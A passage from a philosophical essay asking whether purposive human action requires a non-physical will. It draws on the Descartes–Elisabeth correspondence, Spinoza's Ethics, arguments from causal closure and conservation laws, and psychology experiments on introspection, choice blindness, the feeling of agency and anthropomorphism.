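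Together with the frogs, the embryos and the homeostat, these patients make it hard to argue that any one of the familiar marks of purpose needs a directing mind. Finding new means, replacing a missing part, correcting an error and feeling an urge can all come from physical causes, though Driesch and James had each given reasons to think a machine could not do one of these things. A mason who works for years from a plan, and could explain why the temple faces east, still does much more than a frog wiping its thigh. Believers in a non-physical will can still appeal to the mason, but they have to base their case on the plan and the reasons rather than on how the mason adjusts when a stone does not fit.

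## How a non-physical will could move a body

Even if the mason's plan belongs to a non-physical mind, the temple gets built only if the mason's arms move, so the mind must act on the body. Spinoza asked by what means it does so, how much motion it can give and how fast. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia had asked Descartes much the same question in 1643.

### Elisabeth's question

In her letter to Descartes of 6 May, Princess Elisabeth asks how a soul that is only a thinking thing can affect the animal spirits and so produce voluntary actions (*Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth*, modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2017). How a thing moves, she writes, seems to depend on how hard it is pushed, on the manner of the push, and on the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and having a shape requires extension. Descartes denied that the soul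 is extended, and Elisabeth could not see how an immaterial thing could touch anything.

Descartes could not easily dismiss this objection, because he himself explained the movements of bodies by contact. He replied that we have a separate basic notion of the union of soul and body, and that we go wrong if we try to understand the soul's power by comparing it with one body pushing another. His example was weight, which many philosophers thought of as a distinct thing that carries a rock towards the centre of the earth. They had no trouble conceiving how weight moved the rock, even though they did not imagine it pressing on the rock like a hand. Descartes considered this theory false, but he thought people found it easy to conceive only because they already knew from inner experience how a soul moves a body.

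Elisabeth answered that she did not see why a mistaken idea of weight should persuade her that something immaterial can move a body. She suggested that the idea might be "a fiction produced by ignorance of what really moves rocks", and that people supposed an immaterial cause because they perceived no material one. Spinoza would attack the same inference in the *Ethics* 34 years later. In the case of weight, Descartes agreed that the immaterial cause did not exist.

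She added that she would find it easier to believe that the soul has matter and extension. Descartes told her to feel free to think so, since that is what it means to conceive the soul as united to the body, but he still held that the two are distinct. He admitted that the human mind cannot clearly conceive their distinctness and their union at once, because it would have to think of them as both one thing and two. On 1 July Elisabeth wrote that her senses showed her that the soul moves the body but not how, and that the soul might therefore have unknown properties, perhaps including extension. No reply from Descartes survives, and by November they were discussing geometry.

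Elsewhere Descartes was blunter. He said that the whole difficulty comes from a false supposition, which nobody can prove, that two substances with different natures cannot act on each other (quoted in Peterman, *Descartes and Spinoza*). According to Doggett, in *Moving Cartesian Bodies*, he told a young visitor, Frans Burman, that the interaction was very difficult to explain but that experience made it undeniable. We can indeed know that one thing causes another without knowing how, as doctors did with aspirin. But we experience wanting to raise an arm and then raising it, and materialists experience this too. Montero and Papineau allow that this experience may reveal a mental cause, but point out that showing it reveals an irreducible one is a separate task.

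However, physicists no longer accept Elisabeth's premise about contact. They explain movement by fields, which can occupy the same place as the things they affect, so a modern interactionist need not explain how a soul could touch a nerve. According to Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, the requirement that has replaced contact is that anything non-physical that influences matter must appear in the equations that describe how matter moves. Elisabeth could now ask what the will adds to those equations and in which parts of the brain, and interactionists have no agreed answer.

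### A gland in the middle of the brain

In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes placed the soul's principal seat, where it acts on the body, in the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain. He chose it partly because most other parts of the brain come in pairs. According to Spinoza's summary in the Preface to Part 5 of the *Ethics*, the gland hangs so delicately that the slightest motion of the animal spirits can move it, and this is how the mind feels what happens in the body. The mind can also move the gland by willing, and the gland then drives the spirits towards the nerves.

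On this theory, nature has joined each volition to a particular motion of the gland. Your pupils widen when you want to look at something far away, but you cannot widen them just by wanting to, because the necessary motion is joined to the wish to look. Habit can join the motions to other thoughts, and Descartes concluded that even the weakest soul could, with proper training, gain absolute power over its passions.

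Descartes's proposal that the will moves the body through the pineal gland is much more informative than "the mind did it", and it can be tested. Surgeons have since removed the gland from patients with tumours, and the patients can still move voluntarily. Its main known function is to release melatonin, a hormone that helps to regulate sleep. Spinoza had already doubted the anatomy, writing that no gland is placed where it could move as easily and in as many ways as Descartes claimed, and that not all the nerves reach the cavities of the brain.

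An interactionist could answer those objections by choosing another part of the brain, but Spinoza's other objections apply wherever the mind is supposed to act. He asked for the immediate cause of the union between a thought and a particle of matter, and complained that Descartes could only appeal to God. Descartes had often criticised the scholastics for explaining things by "occult" (hidden) qualities, and Spinoza was amazed that he then adopted a hypothesis more occult than any of theirs.

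Spinoza also asked how much motion the mind can give the pineal gland, and how firmly it can hold the gland in place. A soldier may resolve to face the enemy and train himself to connect this resolution with the bodily motions of boldness. But when he sees the enemy, the animal spirits may push the gland into a position in which he can think only of running away. Descartes could not say whether the resolution or the spirits would be stronger. Spinoza thought nobody could, because volition and motion have no common measure.

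That last claim goes too far. Temperature and length have no common measure either, but engineers know how many millimetres a steel rail lengthens for each degree its temperature rises. In principle, someone could discover a similar rule relating resolutions to glands. But Descartes had no such rule, so his promise of absolute power over the passions was unsupported.

### Steering without pushing

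Descartes believed that the total "quantity of motion" in the world never changes. He calculated it by multiplying each body's size by its speed, ignoring direction. A mind that only redirected the animal spirits would therefore leave the total unchanged. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected that Descartes had the wrong law. Momentum stays constant when bodies collide, and it is mass multiplied by velocity, which includes direction.

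For example, a 2-gram particle is moving east at 3 centimetres per second when a mind turns it north without changing its speed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mass × speed | 6 | 6 |
| Kinetic energy (½ × mass × speed²) | 9 | 9 |
| Momentum towards the east | 6 | 0 |
| Momentum towards the north | 0 | 6 |

Descartes's quantity and the energy are the same before and after, but 6 units of eastward momentum have disappeared and 6 units of northward momentum have appeared without a source. If the particle had bounced off a wall, the wall would have recoiled, taking up 6 units of momentum to the east and 6 to the south, but a mind without mass cannot recoil in this way.

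In a passage of the *Theodicy* (1710) that Pitts quotes, Leibniz wrote that the soul could not act physically on the body without "a complete derangement of the laws of Nature". He concluded that minds and bodies never affect each other and that God has arranged for them to agree, like two clocks that always show the same time.

### The argument from causal closure

Contemporary philosophers usually argue from causal closure rather than from momentum:

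1. Mental causes, such as decisions, have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of mental causes do not generally have two independent sufficient causes.
4. So the mental causes of physical effects are themselves physical.

Epiphenomenalists avoid the conclusion by denying premise 1, and interactionists usually deny premise 2. Spinoza could not accept the argument as it stands, because he allows no causation between mind and body. Premise 2 must also be stricter, because light from the chair might be a sufficient physical cause of the walker's turn but act through a non-physical decision. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, therefore requires a sufficient *immediate* physical cause, with nothing non-physical in between.

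Papineau defends premise 3 with the example of a man struck at the same moment by a bullet and a bolt of lightning, either of which would have killed him. This can happen by chance. But if every decision were like this, a non-physical cause and an independent physical cause would coincide each time anyone fetched a cup, and something would have to explain why. He can think of no plausible explanation.

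The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used similar reasoning, known as the *exclusion argument*, against people who do not believe in souls but hold that mental properties are not reducible to physical ones. Suppose that wanting a cup is a property of the walker's brain, distinct from the pattern of firing in its cells. Kim took an event to be a thing's having a property at a time, so the wanting and the firing are two events even though they happen in one brain. By closure, the firing is already sufficient to move the legs. The wanting must then be identical with some physical property, do nothing, or duplicate what the firing does. An irreducible mental cause therefore faces this problem even if there are no souls.

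The exclusion argument might seem to rule out ordinary physical causes too. The moving air in a hurricane is sufficient to destroy a house, but the hurricane still destroys it, because the hurricane consists of that air. Papineau thinks that materialists can say something similar about mental causes that depend entirely on physical ones without being strictly identical to them, since it is then no coincidence that the two occur together. Kim was less willing to accept this, and Donald Davidson instead held that each mental event is itself a physical event. Someone who thinks that a decision adds something that no physical facts determine cannot use any of these replies.

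### Where the evidence for closure comes from

The argument's strength depends on premise 2. Papineau traced the history of that premise in "The Rise of Physicalism" (2001). As the blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011) summarises it, the evidence built up slowly over centuries and became overwhelming only in the mid-twentieth century.

Physics has implied closure in some periods but not in others. Papineau (2005) notes that Leibniz's physics implied it, because Leibniz held that bodies change their motion only when they collide, and that the laws of collision fix the result. Isaac Newton's physics did not imply closure, because it accepted forces such as gravity that act without collisions, and set no limit on how many kinds there might be. His followers added magnetic and chemical forces, and some added vital and mental forces found only in living or thinking things.

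By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had concluded that all forces conserve energy. A ball thrown upwards loses kinetic energy as it rises, but gains an equal amount of potential energy, which turns back into kinetic energy as it falls. Conservation ruled out forces that appear at random and create energy. Papineau thinks it still allowed a mental force that follows strict laws and always returns the energy it takes.

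For Papineau, the strongest evidence against such forces came from physiology. Researchers studied nerves, muscles and the chemistry inside cells in detail, and found no sign of anything but ordinary physical forces. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. From measurements of how sodium and potassium cross the fibre's membrane, they calculated the shape and speed of the impulse, and both were close to what they observed. This is stronger evidence than a failure to notice a mental force, because the known causes accounted for the size of the effect.

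Closure is hard to state precisely because "physical" can mean different things. If it means whatever current physics includes, closure is probably false, since physicists will no doubt discover new things. If it means whatever a perfect future physics would include, we do not know what closure amounts to. Papineau suggests that for this purpose "physical" can mean "not essentially mental or biological". Closure is then the claim that causes of this kind are always enough to produce physical effects, whatever else physicists discover. The argument needs only this claim, and the physiological evidence bears directly on it.

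### Do conservation laws beg the question?

Many philosophers still use a shorter argument: a non-physical mind that acted on the body would violate the conservation of energy, energy is conserved, and so there is no such mind. Pitts calls this the "brain-free" argument, because people make it without examining a brain, and objects that it begs the question.

His reason comes from a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. For theories of the kind physicists treat as fundamental, energy conservation goes together with laws that are the same at all times, and momentum conservation with laws that are the same in all places. Pitts illustrates this with gravity. A stone at rest has potential energy *mgz*, where *m* is its mass, *g* the strength of gravity and *z* its height. If *g* changes over time, the energy changes at the rate

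*m* × *z* × (rate of change of *g*).

If a 2-kilogram stone sits on a shelf 3 metres up and *g* rises from 10 to 11 metres per second squared, the stone's potential energy rises from 60 to 66 joules although nobody has touched it. Pitts suggests that interactionists should think of the will as an outside influence of this sort. It would act in one person's brain at certain moments, so the laws would vary with time and place, and conservation would fail where it acts.

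The conservation laws hold only where nothing acts from outside. Anyone who assumes that they hold in the brain is therefore assuming that no non-physical will acts there. If the brain were an exception, energy would still be conserved everywhere else, and engineers routinely study systems that gain energy from outside. So an exception would not make physics, chemistry, biology and even economics collapse, contrary to what the philosopher Mario Bunge predicted.

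Other dualists have tried to keep the conservation laws intact. Gibb (2015) argues that interactionists may deny that redistributing energy always takes energy, so a mind could rearrange the energy already in the brain. Pitts replies that conservation holds at each place, so if energy vanishes from one nerve cell and appears in another without crossing the space between them, conservation has failed in both cells. Another suggestion is that the soul slightly alters a constant of nature inside the head. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, point out that varying a constant in this way would also break the conservation laws.

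White (2017), in *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism*, proposes that mental forces might conserve energy because all the known basic forces do. Pitts answers that mental forces could not conserve energy if they act only in some places and at some times. They might if the mind had its own store of energy and obeyed its own fixed equations, but then it would be hard to say how the mind differed from one more physical field.

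Pitts is right about the logic of the brain-free argument. Physicists do not treat conservation as beyond question either. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* mentions the steady-state model of the universe, in which matter continually comes into existence. Cosmologists took the model seriously, and most gave it up because of astronomical observations. But this does not make the laws' success elsewhere irrelevant. Brains consist of the same kinds of atoms as livers and steam engines, and those atoms have behaved in the same way wherever anyone has checked. Pitts replies that this sample is biased, since Descartes too would have expected energy to be conserved in the stomach and the elbows. How far we should generalise then depends on how good the independent arguments for dualism are. Someone who finds them weak has no more reason to expect an exception in the brain than in any other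 object.

### Looking in the brain

No one has fully tested closure in a working brain. Hodgkin and Huxley studied a nerve fibre removed from a squid, so their experiments did not test closure during a decision. To test it directly, researchers would have to record every physical influence on each of the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells while a person makes a decision, and show that those influences fully account for what the cells do.

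Measurements of the whole body's energy are too imprecise to detect a small contribution from a non-physical will. In the 1890s the physiologist Max Rubner found that the heat dogs gave off matched the energy they got from food to within about 1 per cent. A resting person uses roughly 100 watts, so a 1 per cent error would be about 1 watt, and a will that contributed a thousandth of a watt would have escaped notice. Montero and Papineau consider the possibility that physiologists have looked in the wrong place, like a man who looks for his keys under a street light although he dropped them in a dark alley. They reply that no other kind of empirical investigation has found irreducible mental causes either. That is a fair reply, but it adds little unless those other investigations could have found such causes.

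Pitts cites a 1999 study in which David Wilson estimated the least a mind would have to do to make a nerve cell fire, for instance by opening channels in its membrane or triggering the release of a chemical signal. Wilson concluded that even this would require a disturbance significantly larger than quantum uncertainty allows. The neuroscientist Peter Clarke thought that, given the evidence from neuroscience as a whole, the only "even remotely" defensible soul was one that acts on the brain for very particular purposes, such as free will. Pitts regards this as the right kind of criticism because it depends on facts about brains.

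### Room in quantum chance

Quantum mechanics, on its usual interpretation, leaves some events to chance. Two atoms can be in exactly the same state, yet one decays while the other does not. Karl Popper and John Eccles were among those who thought that this indeterminacy might allow the mind to influence the brain. Eccles later proposed that the mind alters the probability that a nerve ending releases its chemical signal.

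Papineau replies that closure also covers chances. Physical causes fix the probability of each outcome, and a mind that affected the outcomes would presumably change those probabilities. Suppose the physical state of a nerve ending gives it a 30 per cent chance of releasing its signal. In 1,000 trials we would expect about 300 releases, and seldom fewer than 270 or more than 330. If a will raised the number to 500 whenever a person decided to move, physical causes would not have fixed the chances. Researchers who could observe enough trials would detect the difference.

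An interactionist could suppose that the will chooses when the releases happen but keeps their number at 300. People's decisions would then have to come out in exactly the proportions that physics predicts, whatever their reasons for deciding. A person who had good reason to move on 500 occasions would have to decline on about 200 of them. The will would also have to coordinate many nerve endings, since a single release hardly ever moves a leg. This is possible, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence. The randomness of the releases is no reason to believe it, since uranium atoms also decay at random without any act of will.

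### Evidence or ignorance of exceptions?

The case for closure rests partly on the absence of known exceptions, which is strong evidence only against a will whose effects on nerve cells would be large enough to notice. It also rests on positive evidence: when physiologists have been able to measure the causes acting on a nerve or a muscle, those causes have generally accounted for what it did. Believers in closure generalise from the cells that physiologists have studied to the cells that they have not. They could be wrong, but this is an ordinary way to reason from evidence, whereas people who credit the unexplained cases to a non-physical will have no measured case to generalise from. A nerve cell that reliably fired without enough physical input when its owner decided to move would give them one and would count heavily against closure, but nobody has found such a cell.

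## Whether people posit a will where they do not know the causes

People who get up to fetch a cup usually feel that only their own decision made them get up, and that they could have stayed in the chair. Spinoza thought he could explain this conviction without assuming it was true. In the note to Part 3, Proposition 2 of the *Ethics*, he writes that people believe themselves free because they are conscious of their actions and unaware of the causes that determine them. Psychologists have since tested how well people know why they do things, and whether they more readily see a mind in something they cannot predict.

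### The drunkard, the dreamer and the stone

Spinoza's opponents appealed to the feeling that the mind alone decides whether we speak or stay silent. Spinoza replies, in the translation that Lander University reprints, that people find their tongues harder to control than anything else. Some people conclude that they are free only about things they want moderately, because they can put aside a mild wish by thinking of something else, but not a violent one. Spinoza thinks they would claim to be free about everything if they had never regretted an action or knowingly taken a worse course.

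Spinoza gives examples of people who feel free but whom the rest of us would not call free. A baby believes that it freely wants milk. A drunk man believes that he freely decides to say things he will later regret saying. The drunk man is the better example because we cannot ask a baby what it believes. We know that drink made him talk, but he still felt that he was speaking freely.

In dreams, too, we seem to decide freely to say something or to keep a secret. Spinoza thinks it would be foolish to say that the mind makes two sorts of decision, illusory ones in dreams and free ones when awake, and he concludes that people who believe in free decisions "dream with their eyes open". This argument is weak, because we also see chairs in dreams, and it does not follow that real chairs play no part in what we see when awake.

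Spinoza's most famous example comes from Letter 58, to Georg Hermann Schuller, which Spinoza Web dates to after 8 October 1674. Something has pushed a stone, and the stone keeps moving. If the stone could think, and knew that it was trying as hard as it could to keep moving, it would believe that it was completely free and moved only because it wanted to.

Spinoza's example of the stone shows that feeling free is poor evidence of being free. If a creature whose every movement has a determining cause is just as likely to feel free as one whose movements have none, then by Bayes' theorem the feeling does not change the odds that a creature is free. But the example does not show that human decisions have determining causes. A stone can't go round a chair, and Spinoza's claim that every individual thing, however complicated, is determined as the stone is comes from his general theory of causes.

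The letter answers objections from Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who had said that his reasons for writing led him to write but did not force him, much like the recent claim that people are inclined to speak but not impelled. Spinoza replies that the reasons made Tschirnhaus want to write, rather than making him write against his will, and that on another day, in a different mood, they might not have made him want to. A cause need not feel like compulsion, but this doesn't prove that the reasons and the mood together were enough to make him write.

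Spinoza also saw that learning the causes would not remove the feeling of freedom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza*, the note to Part 2, Proposition 35 compares this feeling to the way the sun looks about two hundred feet away even to someone who knows its true distance. So ignorance cannot be the only cause of the feeling. It could still explain the belief that we are free, because someone who knows the sun's true distance no longer believes it is as near as it looks.

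### Stockings and detergent

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for an explanation, they give whatever cause seems plausible. If the real cause happens to be plausible, they are right, but not because they observed the cause.

In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. The researchers had also found a preference for the right among 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

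In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word association task. Students who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

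These figures also show that some of the students may have been right. If 10 per cent would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it after learning the pairs did not need the cue, and their mother's detergent may well be the correct explanation. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor under study. They also admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports.

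Spinoza claimed that people do not know the causes of their choices and that they therefore believe in a free will. Nisbett and Wilson's results support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, because the students cited ordinary causes, such as the detergent and their mothers, rather than a power of choosing that nothing determines.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision. Introspection, if it works, would instead reveal the process of deciding, so the study did not test it. This objection may defend introspection, but it does not help a believer in a non-physical will, who needs experience to reveal the cause of the decision.

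More recent evidence shows that people often know what mattered to them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make a hundred choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed in nine respects, such as size or the quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights they calculated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but leaving these people out lowered the averages only slightly. Participants also reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices could estimate them, so they were not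 just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues' participants were weighing features they could see and were thinking about, while Nisbett and Wilson's were under an influence they had no reason to look for. And knowing that you chose a flat for its kitchen does not tell you why kitchens matter so much to you. Spinoza expected people to know what they want but not what causes them to want it, so he could accept both sets of results.

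### The wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to look at pairs of photographs of women and choose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent counting those they mentioned later. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, though a few described the face they had originally picked. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

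Later experiments suggest that people are less blind than this. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer fault halfway through a similar task and sent in an actor to repair it. When the actor seemed incompetent, 44 per cent of the students reported the next swap, compared with 11 per cent when he seemed competent and 13 per cent when there was no fault. The difference was no longer statistically significant at the swap after that. The paper also cites work by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, in which detection was 33 per cent without a guided interview about the choice and 80 per cent with one.

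People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) used a computer to make the swaps and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, with colour photographs, 41 people reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time but picked out 84 per cent afterwards, and their pupils had widened at swaps they did not report. Ten people reported nothing during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. In the second experiment, with black-and-white faces, pupils again widened at unreported swaps, but people picked out only 43 per cent afterwards. So politeness or indifference probably explains some of the original effect, though with faces people may also have failed to notice or remember the swaps.

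Eight of the ten who said nothing admitted that they had given reasons for choosing a picture they knew they had not chosen. Evidently people can easily give fluent, sincere-sounding reasons whether or not they believe them, which is a problem for anyone who relies on people's own explanations.

### Feeling that one did it

While Nisbett and Wilson studied explanations, the psychologist Daniel Wegner studied the experience of willing. He held that people feel they have willed an action when a matching thought comes to mind just before it and no other cause is obvious. On this theory, the experience is an inference about the action's cause rather than a perception of it.

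Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this in 1999. A student and a second person, secretly working for the experimenters, both rested their fingers on a small board that moved a cursor over a picture of many objects. They stopped every half minute or so, and the student rated how much he or she had intended the stop. On some rounds the accomplice forced a stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the student heard the word "swan" through headphones before or after the stop. Students rated their intention at roughly 60 out of 100 when the word came one or five seconds before the stop, and at roughly 45 when it came thirty seconds before or one second after.

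The difference is modest, and the students' hands were on the board throughout. They may have felt, correctly, that they had helped to move it, and been unsure only how much. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can feel they willed something they had no part in. A later series of experiments, reported by Pronin, Wegner and colleagues in *Everyday Magical Powers*, comes closer to showing this. People who had been led to think ill of someone before taking part in a supposed voodoo hex were more likely to believe that they had harmed their victim. Spectators who had first imagined a basketball player succeeding were more likely to feel that they had influenced his shots.

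The opposite mistake, in which people attribute their own actions to something else, is better evidence of how people come to posit a will. Wegner and Valerie Fuller asked students to answer easy questions for a partner by sensing the tiny movements of the partner's fingers. The partner was an accomplice who heard no questions. The students pressed the correct key 87 per cent of the time, so the answers must have been their own, yet they credited the partner with 37 per cent of the influence. Dowsers make a similar mistake. A slight turn of the wrists makes a forked stick swing sharply, and because dowsers do not notice the turn, they report that the stick moves by itself. Some people then credit the movement to a force that knows where the water is. In these cases people posit an agent because they do not know the bodily cause, much as Spinoza said.

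Wegner concluded that conscious will shows what we *think* we have caused and is "not a revelation of the causal sequence". Many readers took him to mean that intentions never cause actions. *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?* (Marvan 2021) argues that this is a misreading, and that Wegner meant only that the feeling of agency is not completely reliable. The experiments support no more than that, because the feeling could sometimes be wrong even if intentions do cause actions.

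### Libet's clock

In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards the participants said where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. By their reports, the wish came about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. But electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of activity, the *readiness potential*, starting about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Many people concluded that the brain decides about a third of a second before the person does. Libet thought the conscious will still had time to veto the movement.

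Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation in 2012. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Researchers measure the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. The average therefore shows a gradual rise, because it leaves out the upward drifts that never reached the threshold. On this account, the brain has not yet decided to move during the early build-up. It commits at the threshold, close to the time when people report the wish to move.

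Researchers have not settled which reading is right. In 2020 Eoin Travers and colleagues searched recordings for similar build-ups at times when nobody moved and found little sign of them, which counts against the idea that the build-ups are just ordinary drift. In 2024 Jake Gavenas and colleagues showed that random fluctuations alone can produce slow build-ups in a simulated network of nerve cells, so the idea is at least workable. The potential may also have little to do with decisions that people care about. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues found it before arbitrary choices between charities, but not before choices that could bring one of the charities a real donation of $1,000.

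Either reading is compatible with Spinoza's view. If Libet was right, the brain prepares the movement before the person knows of any wish to move. If Schurger and his co-authors were right, fluctuations that nobody notices help to determine when the person moves. An interactionist can also accept either reading, by saying that the will acted earlier, when the participant agreed to sit in front of the clock and flex a wrist from time to time. By design, the experiment gave participants no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so it leaves out most of what a will is supposed to do.

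### Triangles, gadgets and chatbots

If people posit a will when they do not know the cause, they should do so for other things as well as for themselves. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a box with an opening flap, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people. They described a chase and an escape, with the large triangle as a bully and the small triangle and the disc perhaps as a couple.

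The film shows that people readily see intentions, but not that they do so because they don't know the causes. Once a viewer sees a chase, the shapes' next movement is fairly easy to guess, and the pattern of movement may be enough to suggest a purpose.

Adam Waytz and colleagues (2010) tested whether people attribute more mind to unpredictable things. People who said that their computers often went wrong were more inclined to say that the computers seemed to have minds of their own. That is only a correlation, and irritable people might be more likely to say both. But the researchers also varied predictability in experiments. Participants credited gadgets with more mind when the descriptions made them sound unpredictable, and a robot with more mind when its answers to yes-or-no questions were hard to guess than when it nearly always gave the same one. Offering people money to predict a robot's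 behaviour had a similar effect. People who were told to think of a thing as human-like also felt that they understood it better.

This result is the closest match to Spinoza's diagnosis, because being unable to predict something made people see more mind in it. Doing so gave them a feeling of understanding, but people can feel that they understand something when they do not. For example, deciding that a printer is being spiteful does not help anyone find where the paper has jammed.

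*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the psychologist Justin Barrett's evolutionary explanation of why people see agents where there are none. Mistaking a rustling bush for a predator does little harm, but failing to notice a real predator can be fatal, so natural selection would favour people who see agents too often. The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to test against the alternative that people simply reuse their explanations of other people because they know those best.

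Chatbots give people another reason to see a mind. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, followed very simple rules, but users credited it with understanding and sympathy. Freire and colleagues suggest that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer, just as knowing how far away the sun is does not change how it looks. In a survey of 300 Americans that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, 67 per cent credited ChatGPT with at least some capacity for experience. In a larger American survey by the Sentience Institute in 2023, about one person in five said that some existing AI was sentient.

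These surveys were about consciousness, so they are only indirect evidence about will. They also complicate the explanation from ignorance, because Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more conscious experience to it. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, heavy users should have attributed less. But a person can talk to a chatbot every day without learning how it works, and fluent conversation is normally good evidence of a mind. No survey can establish whether such systems have intentions of their own.

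### A habit that is sometimes right

People apply the same habit of explanation to the triangles and to the person in the kitchen. They are wrong about the triangles, but the person does want a cup, so the mistakes do not show that every explanation by will is false. Still, because people also see a will where there is none, the ease with which they see one behind an action is not a good reason to believe in a non-physical will. Its defenders need evidence that does not depend on how obvious it feels.

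The mistakes also do not show that the true causes are bodily. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers chose the stockings on the right because of a habit of looking along the whole row before deciding. This is a psychological explanation, and it leaves open whether habits are physical. An interactionist could accept it and add that a non-physical mind has habits it does not notice. Descartes could not easily have said this, because he held that the mind is conscious of all its own thoughts. He would have had to attribute the habit, and therefore part of the shopper's choice, to the body.

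## Spinoza's alternative to a separate will, and how it differs from materialism

Spinoza thought that a person's mind and body are one thing, which we can understand either as thinking or as taking up space. He therefore did not have to say, as Descartes would have, whether the shoppers' unnoticed habit belonged to the mind or to the body. His argument that mind and body are one thing has several steps, some weaker than others.

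### Two attributes, one order

The argument begins with Part 1, Proposition 10 of the *Ethics*, which says that we must conceive each attribute through itself. Spinoza defines a substance as something that exists in itself and that we can conceive without the concept of anything else. An attribute is what the intellect perceives as the essence, or basic nature, of a substance, so we must be able to conceive an attribute in the same way. Facts about shape and motion therefore do not help us understand what thinking is, and facts about thinking do not help us understand what it is to be spatial.

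Descartes also held that we can conceive of mind and body separately, and inferred that they are two things. Spinoza replies that one substance can have several attributes, however separately we conceive of them. In 1663 his disciple Simon de Vries asked him how that could be. Van Cleve, in *Two Problems in Spinoza's Theory of Mind*, suggests an answer. A person can think of a right-angled triangle without thinking of Pythagoras's theorem, but it does not follow that the theorem could be false of such a triangle. To show that, the person would have to conceive clearly of a right-angled triangle that breaks the theorem. Descartes claimed to do the equivalent for the mind by conceiving of it existing without a body. If Spinoza meant only that we can think about thought without thinking about bodies, he never granted Descartes's premise. Van Cleve finds both meanings in the *Ethics*, so this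 may not be what Spinoza had in mind.

Spinoza believed there is only one substance, which he called God or Nature. Particular things are *modes*, or ways in which that substance exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a mode to a wrinkle in a rug, which is not a second object lying on top of the rug.

Part 2, Proposition 6 extends the independence of the attributes to causes. According to an axiom in Part 1, knowing an effect involves knowing its cause. If a body caused a thought, we could not understand the thought without understanding something about bodies. Spinoza thinks this would violate the independence of the attributes, so thoughts must have their causes in thought, and movements must have theirs in extension.

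Van Cleve does not see how this follows. We may be able to understand thought in general without extension, but that does not show that we can understand every particular thought without it. Similarly, someone can understand what a debt is without knowing anything about horses, but may not understand why a certain man is in debt until they hear that his horse came last. This gap in the argument is serious because Spinoza's ban on causation between mind and body rests on this step.

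According to Part 2, Proposition 7, ideas have the same order and connections as things. In the note, Spinoza says, for example, that a circle in nature and the idea of that circle are one thing expressed in two ways. Whenever one bodily event causes another, the idea of the first causes the idea of the second. Van Cleve lists three ways to explain such a perfect match: God arranges it, laws of nature connect minds with bodies, or the matching items are identical, which is the explanation Spinoza chose.

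In the proof of Part 3, Proposition 2, Spinoza argues that whatever makes the mind think is a mode of thought, and therefore not a body. Whatever makes a body move or rest is another body, and therefore not a mind. That other body was moved by a third, and so on. In the note to the proposition, he concludes that a mental decision and a bodily appetite are the same thing.

### The walk to the cupboard as Spinoza describes it

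Applied to the cup, this gives two accounts of one series of events. In simplified form, they are:

| Under extension | Under thought |
|---|---|
| Light from the chair changes the state of the walker's brain | The walker sees the chair |
| That state, with others already present, leads to a new one | The walker judges that the chair is in the way and decides to go left |
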